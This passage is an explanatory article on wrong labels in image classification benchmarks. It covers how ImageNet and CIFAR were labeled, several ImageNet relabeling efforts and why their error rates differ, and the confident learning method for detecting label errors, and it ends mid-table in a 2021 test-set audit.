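# Label errors in standard image benchmarks and their effect on trained models, with random label flipping as a measure

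## Image benchmarks, their labels and how labels go wrong

An image classification benchmark is a fixed collection of pictures, each with a recorded class, or label, such as "cat" or "truck". Researchers use it to train and compare programs that name what a picture shows. Because everyone works with the same pictures and labels, researchers can compare scores from different laboratories directly, and the field has measured much of its progress this way for about three decades. Four benchmarks come up often in research on wrong labels: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs of everyday things) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes).

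All four contain mislabeled pictures. Researchers call such errors label noise, whatever their cause, and the share of wrong labels in a set is its noise rate. The evidence concerns both how many labels are wrong and how much the errors matter, which includes how much accuracy a model loses by learning from them and whether they change which of two models looks better. The noise rate alone doesn't determine the harm, because a high rate may do little damage and a low one may still reverse the ranking of two closely matched models.

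### How a benchmark scores a model

A benchmark is usually split into a training set, a validation set and a test set. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters so that its outputs better fit the labels of the training pictures. Researchers use the validation set to choose between versions of the model, for instance to decide how long to train or which network design to keep. They use the test set to compute the final score. The sets must be separate because a large network can memorize its training pictures and their labels, so a high score on those pictures is very little evidence of how well it will do on new ones.

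For each test picture, the model produces a probability for every class, and the class with the highest probability is its first guess. Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the first guess matches the accepted label. A model whose first guess matches on 45,000 of 50,000 pictures has a top-1 accuracy of 90%. If a picture's label is wrong, a model that names the object correctly is counted as wrong.

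The organizers of the ImageNet competition saw part of this problem early. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a picture that contains both a strawberry and an apple but is labeled only "strawberry". A model can't tell which fruit it should name, so the organizers gave each model five guesses and counted the picture as correct if any of them matched the label, a measure known as top-5 accuracy. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, which counts only the first guess, is still the most commonly reported measure in visual recognition.

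### Where the images and labels came from

| Benchmark | Classes | Training images | Images for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 (validation set) |

MNIST is the oldest of the four. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology collected handwriting on paper forms from Census Bureau employees and high school students, and software cut the scanned forms into single characters. By 1994 Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges had mixed the two groups' digits and scaled them to 28 by 28 pixels. They mixed the digits because recognition systems trained only on the employees' neat ones had an error rate under 1% on digits of that kind and about 10% on the students'. The ten classes are clearly defined, so the doubtful cases in MNIST come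 mostly from bad handwriting.

The CIFAR pictures came from the web. Groups at MIT and New York University had searched image search engines for every non-abstract English noun in WordNet, a lexical database that groups words by meaning, and shrunk the results to 32 by 32 pixels. The search word served as a rough label for each picture, but Krizhevsky (2009), in *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, judged these labels extremely unreliable and paid students to clean them up. Each student took one class, went through the pictures found by searching for the class name or a narrower word (for "ship", words like "frigate" and "ocean liner"), and removed those that did not belong. The students were paid by the hour, so they had no financial reason to rush, and Krizhevsky reports personally checking every label they submitted. The instructions said that wrongly keeping a picture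 was worse than wrongly dropping one, and that students should reject any picture with two roughly equally prominent objects.

ImageNet also started with WordNet and search engines, but it was too large for such care. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009), in *ImageNet*, searched for each class under all its WordNet synonyms, added words from the broader category ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet"), and repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Only about one search result in ten was accurate, so they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to filter the results. Each worker saw the definition of one class, a link to Wikipedia and a set of candidate pictures, and marked the pictures that contained the object.

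Workers disagreed, so Deng and colleagues collected several votes per picture and varied the number by class. They gathered at least ten votes per picture for a sample from each class and used these to estimate how confident they could be in a label with fewer votes. Two unanimous yes votes gave 97% confidence that a picture showed a cat, but only 83% that it showed a Burmese cat, so pictures of Burmese cats needed more votes. This procedure handles careless workers well but does nothing about mistakes that most workers share.

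The ImageNet benchmark is a subset of this larger database. Russakovsky and colleagues selected 1,000 classes for an annual competition, 120 of them dog breeds, and collected new validation and test images by the same procedure. They kept the labels of the 100,000 test images secret, so researchers outside the competition report their scores on the 50,000 validation images, which in practice serve as ImageNet's test set.

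Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) explain in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that the human check was weak because workers only confirmed or rejected a single proposed label. They did not choose between classes or know what the other classes were. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier. Someone shown a small wiry dog and the name of one breed, without knowing about the other 23, will tend to say yes, so the search engine's mistake stays in the dataset.

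ImageNet workers also had instructions to accept pictures regardless of how many objects they contained, whereas Krizhevsky told the CIFAR-10 students to reject pictures with several equally prominent objects. Later checks suggest that ImageNet has far more pictures with several valid classes than CIFAR-10, as one would expect from these instructions.

ImageNet's builders thought its labels were very accurate. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images by hand and found 5 errors (about 0.3%), whereas Volkov and colleagues estimated that about 12% of the validation labels were wrong. The gap probably comes partly from what each group counted as an error and partly from how much the checkers knew about the competing classes.

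### Five ways a label can fail

Some errors are plain mistakes. One ImageNet validation picture labeled "pier" shows a suspension bridge beside a cliff. ImageNet also has a class for suspension bridges, and anyone comparing the two labels with the picture would pick the right one.

Other label errors take expert knowledge to spot. One image labeled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, a North American rattlesnake. The two snakes evolved a similar appearance independently and look nearly identical to a non-expert. Volkov and colleagues identified the snake through a reverse image search, which led them to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

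A correct label can also cause problems if the picture is a multi-label image, meaning that more than one of the benchmark's classes applies to it. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) shows a picture from the "computer mouse" class that also contains objects from at least 11 other classes, including a keyboard, a monitor, a printer and a desk. A model that answers "desk" is marked wrong even though the picture contains a desk.

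Studies differ on whether a picture that fits more than one class counts as a label error. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) counts pictures as errors when most reviewers saw both the recorded class and a rival one. Volkov and colleagues report multi-label images separately and treat the recorded label as wrong only if it is not among the valid ones. Published error rates are hard to compare without knowing which rule each study used.

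Some images fit none of a benchmark's classes. ImageNet has a class for the black-footed ferret, a wild American species, but most of the validation pictures in that class show domestic ferrets, which have no class of their own. WordNet lists "ferret" as a synonym for the black-footed species, and ImageNet's pictures were collected by searching for such synonyms. A search for "ferret" mostly returns pets, which probably explains the error. Changing the labels cannot fix these pictures, so the pictures have to be removed or the class redefined.

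Finally, two classes can name the same thing. ImageNet separates "laptop" from "notebook computer", a distinction that people no longer make in ordinary use. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures to written class names, on the training pictures of both classes. It classified pictures labeled "laptop" as "notebook" 45% of the time and as "laptop" 36% of the time. A model can score well on these two classes only by learning whatever accidental differences separate the two sets of pictures.

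### Errors in training labels and errors in test labels

The effect of a wrong label depends on which set contains it. In the training set, it changes the model, because training pushes the parameters toward the recorded class. A bridge labeled "pier" therefore pushes the model toward calling bridges piers. Researchers have studied at length whether one such error among a million labels matters.

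A wrong label in the test set changes a model's score but not the model itself. If 6% of test labels are wrong, a model that classified every image correctly would score 94%, and a model that matched the wrong labels as well as the correct ones would score higher. Northcutt and colleagues point out that test labels have received much less scrutiny than training labels, although engineers commonly choose models by comparing test accuracy.

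On ImageNet's "canoe" class, a model's score can change greatly without any change to the model. The training pictures in this class mostly show canoes, but the validation pictures all show kayaks, which have no class of their own in ImageNet. Given the class name "canoe", OpenCLIP recognized 48% of the validation pictures. When Kisel and colleagues changed the name to "kayak", it recognized all of them.

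Errors in training and test labels can reinforce each other, because the same procedure usually produced both sets. ImageNet's "tiger cat" class should contain striped domestic cats, but it also contains many tigers in both the training and validation sets, although tigers have their own class. A model that learns to predict "tiger cat" for some tigers can have that mistake scored as correct, while a model that classifies every tiger correctly is marked wrong on the mislabeled images. If test labels were wrong purely at random, every model would lose roughly the same share of its correct answers, and the ranking of the models would stay the same apart from chance. Errors with a pattern can change the ranking because a model can learn the pattern.

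### Random, class-dependent and image-dependent noise

Researchers classify label noise by what the errors depend on. Random noise doesn't depend on the picture or its class, so every picture has the same chance of a wrong label and every wrong class is equally likely. A picture of a dog is as likely to be labeled "car" as "coyote". Experimenters produce this kind of noise by random label flipping, which replaces a chosen share of the labels, each with another class drawn uniformly at random.

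In class-dependent noise, the chance of each wrong label depends only on the image's true class. Northcutt and colleagues give the example of a tiger, which is more likely to be mislabeled "cheetah" than "CD player". Their method for finding label errors assumes this kind of noise. The assumption is convenient and captures a good deal, but it implies that a tiger half hidden in long grass is no more likely to be mislabeled than one in plain view.

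With image-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label varies from picture to picture, even within a class. When Kisel and colleagues had an expert examine the validation pictures in ImageNet's "mink" class, the expert found 30% ambiguous, for example because the animal was too far away or its distinguishing features were out of sight. These pictures are much more likely to be mislabelled than a sharp close-up of a mink.

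Label errors in real benchmarks are mostly systematic rather than random. Northcutt and colleagues found mainly systematic mislabeling when people reviewed the suspicious pictures, and Kisel and colleagues trace many of ImageNet's errors to the way its builders defined the classes and collected the pictures. Researchers still flip labels at random because this lets them set the exact amount of added noise and record every label they changed. But random flips are less realistic than real errors. On CIFAR-10, random flipping is as likely to relabel a cat as an airplane as it is to relabel it as a dog, while hardly any of Krizhevsky's students would have mistaken a cat for an airplane.

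## Relabeling by people: how many labels are wrong

The most direct way to count wrong labels is to have people label a benchmark's pictures again and compare the new labels with the recorded ones. Research teams have relabeled all or part of ImageNet's validation set at least four times since 2020. Their estimates of the share of wrong labels range from about 3% to 18%, and the estimate from the most thorough effort, published in 2026, is about 12%. The figure for CIFAR-10 is below 1%.

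Relabeling ImageNet is hard because nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind while looking at a picture. The teams that relabeled it in 2020 therefore ran several trained classifiers on each picture and asked people only about the classes that these models predicted. This makes the work possible, but people never judge a class that no model predicted.

### The first relabelings of ImageNet

ImageNet's original workers saw one proposed class at a time and said yes or no. To measure how much that question had shaped the labels, Tsipras and colleagues drew 10,000 validation pictures, ten from each class. For each picture, they combined the recorded label with the five best guesses from each of ten models, which gave about 14 candidate classes. They then repeated the original question, with nine Mechanical Turk workers judging each pairing of picture and class. For nearly 40% of the pictures, the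 workers accepted some other class at least as often as the recorded one. Even when they saw only one object in a picture, they often accepted as many as ten classes.

In a follow-up round, new workers saw the strongest candidate classes for a picture side by side. They picked one class for each distinct object and said which object was the main one. They accepted far fewer classes when they could see the alternatives, which means that much of the earlier confusion came from the way ImageNet's builders had asked the question.

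The follow-up round also showed that 2,156 of the 10,000 pictures contained objects from at least two ImageNet classes. In 650 of these, most workers chose a main object other than the one named by the recorded label. Typical examples are pictures labeled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, in which people notice the military uniform before the helmet.

Clearly wrong labels were much rarer. For 150 pictures, no worker accepted the recorded label, and for another 119, nobody chose it in the follow-up round. Together these make up 2.7% of the sample. This is a very conservative count, because a single vote kept a picture off the list, and a worker who can't tell terriers apart will readily vote for the wrong breed.

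In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabeled the whole validation set. They called their labels ReaL, short for "reassessed labels". They began with 19 models, which together proposed about 13 classes per picture, too many for people to check. They then had five computer vision experts label 256 pictures, and looked for the set of models that proposed the fewest useless classes while including at least 97% of the experts' labels. The resulting set of six models proposed an average of 7.4 classes per picture.

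If all the models agreed with the recorded label, Beyer and colleagues kept it without human review. Five raters reviewed each of the remaining 24,889 images, about half the set. For each of up to eight candidate classes per image, they answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", where "yes" meant they were at least 95% sure. A statistical method then estimated how often each rater made mistakes and combined the answers accordingly. For animals, the researchers counted the recorded label as a sixth vote, reasoning that the original labels drew indirectly on expert websites and that ordinary raters would do worse.

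This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures. Beyer and colleagues dropped the other 3,163 pictures because no class had enough support. The recorded label matched one of the new labels for 90% of the remaining pictures, so about 10% of the recorded labels were wrong by this standard.

Skipping half the pictures saved a lot of work, but it relied on the assumption that a label is right when six models agree with it. Most of these models had learned from ImageNet's own training labels, which contain the same kinds of mistakes as the validation labels, so any mistake that all six had learned stayed in. Beyer and colleagues also showed raters a sample of model answers that disagreed with each set of labels, and asked whether the model or the label was wrong. They found that the new labels had removed more than half of the original mistakes, but were only about as good as the old ones for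 classes that take specialist knowledge to tell apart.

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, relied on fewer people who knew the classes much better. Three of the researchers spent three months marking 182,597 distinct top predictions from 72 models as correct or incorrect. The predictions covered 20,000 ImageNet validation pictures and 20,683 pictures from ImageNetV2, a newer test set that four of the team had built earlier by following ImageNet's procedure. The team produced a 400-page guide to the differences between similar classes, and a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience helped with the hardest breeds. They found that 18.2% of the ImageNet pictures had more than one correct label, and that those pictures had 2.3 correct labels on average.

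After about two months of further training, five people reviewed 2,000 of the pictures again. They added labels to 531 pictures and modified the labels of 239. Shankar and colleagues attributed the modifications to the labelers' better grasp of fine distinctions.

The same five people also classified those 2,000 pictures without seeing any labels. On the ImageNet half, between 92% and 97% of their answers matched a correct label, and on pictures of inanimate objects 97% to 99% did. All five got the same ten pictures wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. The test is somewhat circular because members of the group had also decided which labels were correct, but the two who took no part in the original review did about as well as the others. People with this much training seem reliable on objects and noticeably less so on animals, which make up 410 of the 1,000 classes.

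Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, then checked how complete this careful set of labels was. A panel of five reviewed all 676 validation pictures on which a stronger model than any of the 72 disagreed with the labels, and resolved their own disagreements by discussion. In 298 cases (44%), the model's answer was correct or at least debatable, or the recorded label was wrong. In one case, the model answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no taxi sign. A reviewer identified the city from a bridge in the background and found pictures of taxis there with the same car model and license plate design.

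Many of these gaps arose because people judged only the classes that models had proposed. In 221 of the 676 cases, the model named a class that no earlier model had proposed for that picture, so nobody had judged it. The panel agreed with the model in 140 of those 221 cases. Labels made this way therefore go out of date as models improve, because newer models propose correct classes that older ones missed.

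### ReImageNet

In August 2026, Volkov and colleagues published ReImageNet, a set of labels made from scratch for all 50,000 validation images. Annotators could label any object they noticed, even if no model had suggested it.

They recruited and trained seven people in-house instead of hiring crowd workers. The annotators were between 16 and 50 years old and included dog enthusiasts, car buffs and people with a background in geology, but they were not experts in most of what they labeled. One lead annotator stayed for the whole project and knew enough about machine learning to judge how changing a class would affect model testing. Training included a set of deliberately difficult classes, such as "reflex camera", which covers only some cameras. Annotators who did not do well enough got feedback and more practice before labeling the real images.

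The annotators worked through the classes in 97 groups of related classes. Most groups had about seven classes, but the birds formed a single group of 59. Unlike the original workers, the annotators therefore saw similar classes together. Before labeling anything, each annotator studied the pictures in every class of the group and wrote a definition based on them, because class names are often misleading. For example, ImageNet's class "ear, spike, capitulum" should contain spikes of grain, but nearly all of its pictures show corn. In such cases the team preferred to redefine or rename the class and keep the pictures.

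The annotators then drew a box around each object in a picture and gave the box one or more classes. They could use or ignore suggestions from two models. OWLv2, an object detector, suggested up to five boxes, and OpenCLIP listed its 20 most likely classes, each with example pictures. For animals and plants, the annotators could consult iNaturalist, a website with photographs that experts have verified. They could also mark an object as uncertain and leave it for a later check.

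Volkov and colleagues had to revise their guidelines repeatedly, though they had expected to write them only once. They gave several annotators the same pictures, without telling them about the overlap, and compared the results. This exposed careless work and questions that the guidelines didn't cover, such as whether a toy gun is a gun or whether a face in a mirror is a face. The team added tags for toys and drawings, for reflections, and for objects that people can identify only by reading text.

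The most important revision changed which objects the annotators labeled. At first they had to mark every object they could find. By zooming in, they found things a few dozen pixels wide that they could recognize only from the surroundings, such as the socks of a person near a fountain. The number of labels depended on how hard each annotator looked. Under the revised rule, they labeled the objects that a person notices at first glance.

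The team also compared its annotators with OpenAI's GPT-4o. On a set of difficult pictures where the model's answer differed from theirs, the annotators replaced their labels with its answer or added its answer to theirs about half the time. Volkov and colleagues concluded that people and models do better together than either does alone, and started a second pass through the pictures with the finished guidelines and suggestions from newer models. That pass was unfinished when they published, but they expected it to make only minor changes.

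| What the annotators found | Images | Share of the validation set |
|---|---|---|
| One valid class, and it is the recorded one | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| One valid class, but not the recorded one | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several valid classes, including the recorded one | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several valid classes, but not the recorded one | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No ImageNet class at all | 1,886 | 3.8% |

Volkov and colleagues summarize these results in three figures: about 12% of the recorded labels are wrong, 33.3% of the pictures have several valid classes, and 3.8% have none. The figures overlap because the 12% covers every picture whose recorded class isn't among its valid ones, including the 3.8% with no valid class. Only 57% of the pictures have a single valid class that matches the label, as the benchmark assumes all of them do.

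The 33.3% share of multi-label images depends partly on the labeling rules. Volkov and colleagues attribute this unusually high share to their early instruction to label everything. A single object can also have several classes. A wool cardigan counts as both "cardigan" and "wool", and the software adds "mushroom" to every picture that shows an agaric, because agarics are a kind of mushroom. In 912 of the 16,666 multi-label images, all the labels belong to a single box.

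### Why published ImageNet rates differ

Volkov and colleagues sorted the pictures from the earlier relabelings into the categories they used in their own study, so the studies can be compared by one rule. In the table, a recorded label counts as wrong if it isn't among the labels that people accepted, or if they accepted none.

| Relabeling | Images | Several valid classes | Recorded label not among the accepted ones | No accepted class | Wrong in total |
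|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 18.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Volkov and colleagues (ReImageNet) | 50,000 | 33.3% | 8.3% | 3.8% | 12.1% |
| Beyer and colleagues (ReaL) | 50,000 | 14.9% | 9.1% | 6.3% | 15.4% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 21.6% | 14.8% | 3.2% | 18.0% |

The totals differ by a factor of four even though the rule is the same. Much of the difference probably comes from who did the labeling. The people who knew the classes best found the lowest rate, and untrained crowd workers found the highest. (The estimates of Northcutt and colleagues, about 6% and about 20%, come from a method in which a trained model first picks out suspicious labels.)

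Tsipras and colleagues counted only 2.7% of the labels in their sample as likely mistakes, whereas the table gives 18% for the same sample. They counted a label only if no worker had chosen it. The table's figure includes every label that lost a vote in which the most popular class for each object wins. If five of nine workers mistake a Scotch terrier for a toy terrier, the recorded label "Scotch terrier" loses the vote and counts as wrong. Tsipras and colleagues warn that their workers made such mistakes, so the 18% must include many correct labels.

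In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared ReImageNet and ReaL picture by picture. Guo counted a recorded label as wrong if neither its class nor an equivalent one was among the accepted classes, or if the picture had no accepted class. By this rule, 11.1% of the labels are wrong under ReImageNet and 15.7% under ReaL. For 86% of the pictures, the two relabelings agree on whether the label is right.

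Agreement of 86% is unimpressive because most labels are right. Someone who declared every label correct without looking would agree with ReImageNet on 89% of the pictures. The labels counted as wrong are more informative. Guo found 3,008 that are wrong under both relabelings, 2,402 that are wrong only under ReImageNet and 4,448 that are wrong only under ReaL. Just over half of the errors under ReImageNet are therefore also errors under ReaL, and about 40% of those under ReaL are also errors under ReImageNet. The two relabelings give roughly similar totals but often disagree about which labels are wrong. The 3,008 labels that are wrong under both, about 6% of the set, can most safely be called errors.

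These error rates depend on several decisions, most of all on how to treat pictures whose class people could not settle. ReaL has 3,163 pictures without any accepted class. Its error rate is about 15% if they count as errors and about 10% if they are left out. Guo gives these pictures as the main reason why the rate is higher under ReaL than under ReImageNet, whose annotators could label any object they noticed. Counting them as errors is defensible because ReaL's raters always considered the recorded label and did not confirm it. Leaving them out is also defensible because the raters may simply have been unable to identify the animal, which does not show that the label is wrong.

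ReImageNet's annotators could mark an object as uncertain, and Guo left out the 2% of pictures with such a mark. This probably explains most of the difference between Guo's 11.1% and the 12% of Volkov and colleagues, since annotators tend to be unsure about pictures whose labels are doubtful. Shankar and colleagues were more lenient with some unclear pictures. For example, a shore that could belong to a lake or to the sea could have both labels, so neither would count as an error. This leniency and their knowledge of the classes probably both helped lower their error rate.

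Researchers also have to decide when an object counts as present. Shankar and colleagues describe a picture labeled "picket fence" that shows a bride and groom in front of the fence. All the relabelings in the table would accept the label, because the fence is visible. If a label had to name the main object, errors would also include the 650 pictures, 6.5% of that sample, in which the workers of Tsipras and colleagues chose a different main object. Stricter standards for visibility also raise the error count. ReaL's raters had to be 95% sure before they said yes, and ReImageNet's annotators were not supposed to label objects that they noticed only after a search. Under either rule, a recorded label that names something small or half hidden can count as wrong even though the object is there.

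Some classes are duplicates, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer". ReImageNet's annotators chose one name from each pair and used it consistently, and a list of equivalent classes lets the software accept the other name as well. Without the list, about 50 correctly labeled pictures per pair would count as errors, since every class has 50 validation pictures. Guo's work uses 14 duplicated pairs, so ignoring them could add as many as 700 errors, or 1.4 percentage points.

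ReImageNet's 12% deserves the most weight among the published figures. Its annotators saw similar classes together, could name objects that no model had proposed, and checked all the pictures, including the half that Beyer and colleagues skipped. Shankar and colleagues had more expertise but covered less than half of the validation set, and their labels had many gaps, as Vasudevan and colleagues found.

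### What could still be wrong with ReImageNet

Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that none of their annotators was a wildlife specialist, although ImageNet has hundreds of animal classes. The annotators relied on websites to tell species apart, a task that is difficult even for biologists. The labelers Shankar and colleagues tested had trained for about two months and still made most of their mistakes on animals, so ReImageNet's labels are probably less reliable for animals than for objects. Shankar and colleagues also cite a 2015 study, conducted with experts from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, that estimated that at least 4% of ImageNet's bird pictures are misclassified.

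All seven annotators had a European background and were unfamiliar with some classes, such as "abaya", a robe worn in parts of the Muslim world. They also worked from one shared table of class definitions. This kept them consistent, but if a definition is wrong, they will all apply the same wrong definition to every picture in the class, and comparing their labels will not reveal the error.

The suggestions from models are a subtler problem. The annotators could reject them and did not know which model each came from, but a plausible suggestion may still sway an undecided person. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a relabeling of their own, described in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, by having people classify the same objects with and without a proposed class on the screen. On some sets of pictures, including kitchen objects, people chose the proposed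 class more often when they could see it, but on pictures of street traffic there was hardly any difference. Suggestions seem to matter most when objects are easy to confuse, as they are in many ImageNet classes.

ReImageNet covers only the validation set, so it doesn't show how many of the 1.28 million training labels are wrong. Tsipras and colleagues argue that both sets must have the same systematic problems because the same procedure produced them. Volkov and colleagues make no claim about the training set because its pictures differ from the validation pictures in some classes, such as the canoes and kayaks. The 12% therefore applies to the labels researchers use to score models and is only a rough guide to the labels that models learn from.

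### CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so people can consider all of them at once and don't need models to shorten the list. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected votes from about 50 people on each CIFAR-10 test picture. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, records how the votes were divided, for example 30 for "cat" and 20 for "dog", whereas a single label would hide the disagreement.

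Guo counted a recorded label as wrong if another class received the most of these votes. By this measure, about 80 of the 10,000 test pictures (0.8%) were mislabeled. The low rate fits the care Krizhevsky's students took and the clear differences between the ten classes.

The 0.8% is more an estimate of doubtful labels than a count of proven mistakes. The pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and when one is very blurry, most voters may guess wrong. The students who made the original labels knew which search term had found each picture and the voters did not, so the original label may sometimes be right when the majority is wrong. The rule also leaves out close calls, since a label with 26 of 50 votes counts as correct.

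A label error rate of 0.8% could still matter for comparing the best models. The most accurate classifier in Guo's experiments disagreed with the recorded label on 0.8% of the test pictures, so there are as many doubtful labels as apparent model mistakes, and small differences between top models are hard to interpret.

### Object detection: missing labels in COCO

In object detection, a model has to find every object in a picture and draw a box around it, so labels can also be wrong because they leave objects out. Penquitt and colleagues relabeled four detection benchmarks, including the 5,000 validation pictures of COCO, a set of everyday scenes with 80 classes. People first marked every possible object with a point, then drew boxes, and at least 11 people chose a class for each box. The number of labeled objects in COCO rose from 36,781 to 51,487. The original labels lacked boxes for 16,219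 objects, or 44% of the original total, and had badly placed boxes for another 7,736. Some boxes were missing because COCO marks a crowd as one group, and many of the missing objects are small. The number of missing boxes falls to 2,685 if we count only objects that are at least 40 pixels tall and have a clear majority for one class. Only 254 objects had the wrong class, or 0.7% of the original total, which is close to the rate for CIFAR-10 and far below the rate for ImageNet, which has many similar breeds and species.

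## Finding wrong labels with a trained model

Relabeling ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures took a trained team a lot of work, and the 1.28 million training pictures remained unchecked. It takes less work to train a classifier on the labels, errors included, and have people check only the pictures where its predictions differ from the recorded label. This works because the classifier learns from many pictures. If most photographs of suspension bridges are labeled correctly, the classifier will probably recognize a suspension bridge that is mislabeled "pier".

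When a classifier's prediction disagrees with a label, the classifier may be wrong instead of the label. Researchers therefore judge a detector by its precision, the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and its recall, the share of wrong labels that it flags. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, detectors checked against human labels miss roughly a third to four fifths of the wrong labels, so the number of flags is a poor estimate of the noise rate.

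### Confident learning

The best-known method for finding wrong labels is confident learning, which combines several older ideas (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019, *Confident Learning*). It uses only the recorded labels and a classifier's predicted probabilities for each image, so it works with any kind of classifier, but it assumes the label noise is class-dependent.

The predicted probabilities must be out-of-sample, meaning that they come from a classifier that did not train on the picture in question. Otherwise the network might have memorized a wrong label, which would hide the error. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang therefore split the dataset into four parts, trained on three, predicted the fourth, and repeated this until every picture had a prediction.

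The next step is to set a confidence threshold for each class. The threshold for "dog" is the average probability of "dog" over all pictures labeled "dog". Classifiers are often more confident about some classes than others, and separate thresholds compensate for this. If a network gives high "truck" probabilities to almost anything with wheels, the truck threshold is high too, and a picture needs a very high "truck" probability to count as a truck.

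Here is a small example, in which all the numbers are invented. A dataset has 1,000 pictures: 400 labeled "cat", 400 labeled "dog" and 200 labeled "truck". The thresholds are 0.70 for cat, 0.60 for dog and 0.90 for truck. Three of the pictures look like this:

| Picture | Recorded label | Cat | Dog | Truck | Counts as | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | dog | −0.45 |
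| B | dog | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | no class | −0.15 |
| C | truck | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.92 | truck | +0.86 |

A picture counts toward a class if its probability for that class reaches that class's threshold. Picture A is labeled "cat", but its dog probability of 0.70 is above the dog threshold, so it counts as a probable dog. Picture B's most likely class is "cat", but its cat probability of 0.55 is below the cat threshold, so it counts toward no class. If a picture reaches the thresholds of several classes, it counts toward the most probable of them.

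Counting all 1,000 pictures in this way gives a table of recorded labels against probable true classes. Some pictures, like B, drop out of the count, so the method then scales each row up to the number of pictures that carry that label. In the invented example, 300 of the 400 pictures labeled "cat" reach some threshold, so every number in that row grows by a third. The arrows show the scaling:

| Recorded label | Probably cat | Probably dog | Probably truck | Row total |
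|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 270 → 360 | 30 → 40 | 0 → 0 | 300 → 400 |
| dog | 16 → 20 | 304 → 380 | 0 → 0 | 320 → 400 |
| truck | 4 → 5 | 0 → 0 | 156 → 195 | 160 → 200 |

Dividing every scaled number by 1,000 gives the estimated joint distribution of recorded and true labels. The diagonal entries are for pictures whose label is probably right, here 360 + 380 + 195 = 935, or 93.5%. The remaining 6.5% is the estimated noise rate, which corresponds to 65 wrong labels.

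One can choose which 65 pictures to flag by ranking all the pictures from lowest to highest margin, which is the probability of the recorded label minus the highest probability among the other classes. Picture A has a margin of 0.25 − 0.70 = −0.45 and ranks near the top. Picture B is further down, and picture C is far from the top. The first 65 pictures go to human reviewers.

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang proved that the counting step finds the label errors exactly if two conditions hold. Pictures of a class must be more likely than any other pictures to carry that class's label, and mistakes in the predicted probabilities must never push a picture across a threshold. Real networks do not meet the second condition, so the researchers also tested the method on CIFAR-10. They switched 20% or 40% of the training labels, following randomly generated transition matrices, and compared the labels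 that the method flagged with the ones they had changed.

With 20% wrong labels, the variants of the method had 64% to 70% precision and 86% to 96% recall. With 40%, precision was higher, at 74% to 82%, and recall was 78% to 94%. These are good results, but the test suited the method because the artificial errors were class-dependent, as the method assumes. The error rates were also far higher than in the original CIFAR-10. When errors are rare, wrongly flagging even a small share of the correct labels can produce more false alarms than correctly identified errors.

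The table helped find badly defined classes in ImageNet's training set. Its largest off-diagonal entry was 645 pictures labeled "projectile" that probably showed missiles, followed by 539 bathtubs labeled "tub". The table listed "maillot" twice because ImageNet has two classes with that name. The method also assigned 416 pictures labeled "horned viper" to "sidewinder". Of 500 flagged training pictures that the authors checked, 58% had a real problem, counting wrong labels, overlapping classes and multi-label images.

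### The 2021 audit of test sets

Confident learning became widely known through a 2021 audit by Northcutt and colleagues, who applied it to the test sets of ten benchmarks, six of them image datasets, and had people check the labels it flagged. The audit was the first systematic count of test label errors across so many benchmarks. ImageNet has since been fully relabeled, but the audit's numbers are still the usual reference for some of the other datasets.

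They usually trained a network on a benchmark's training set and then fine-tuned it on the test set with cross-validation, so that every prediction was out-of-sample. For ImageNet, they used a published ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, already trained on the training set.

Five Mechanical Turk workers then looked at each flagged picture. The screen showed the picture next to clear examples of two classes, the recorded one and the one the classifier predicted, in random order. Workers could answer that the picture showed one class, the other, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers chose the recorded class alone. The checks took about five seconds per picture, and the whole review cost $1,623.

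The table gives the results for the image benchmarks. Caltech-256 contains web photographs in 256 object classes, and QuickDraw contains doodles that people made in an online game.

| Benchmark | Pictures | Flagged | Confirmed errors | Share of flags confirmed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 275 | 54 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 2,235 | 585 | 26% | 5.85% |
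| Caltech-256 | 29,780 | 2,360 | 458 | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | 50,000 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | 50.4 million | 6.8 million | 1,870 of 2,500 checked | 75% | about 10% |

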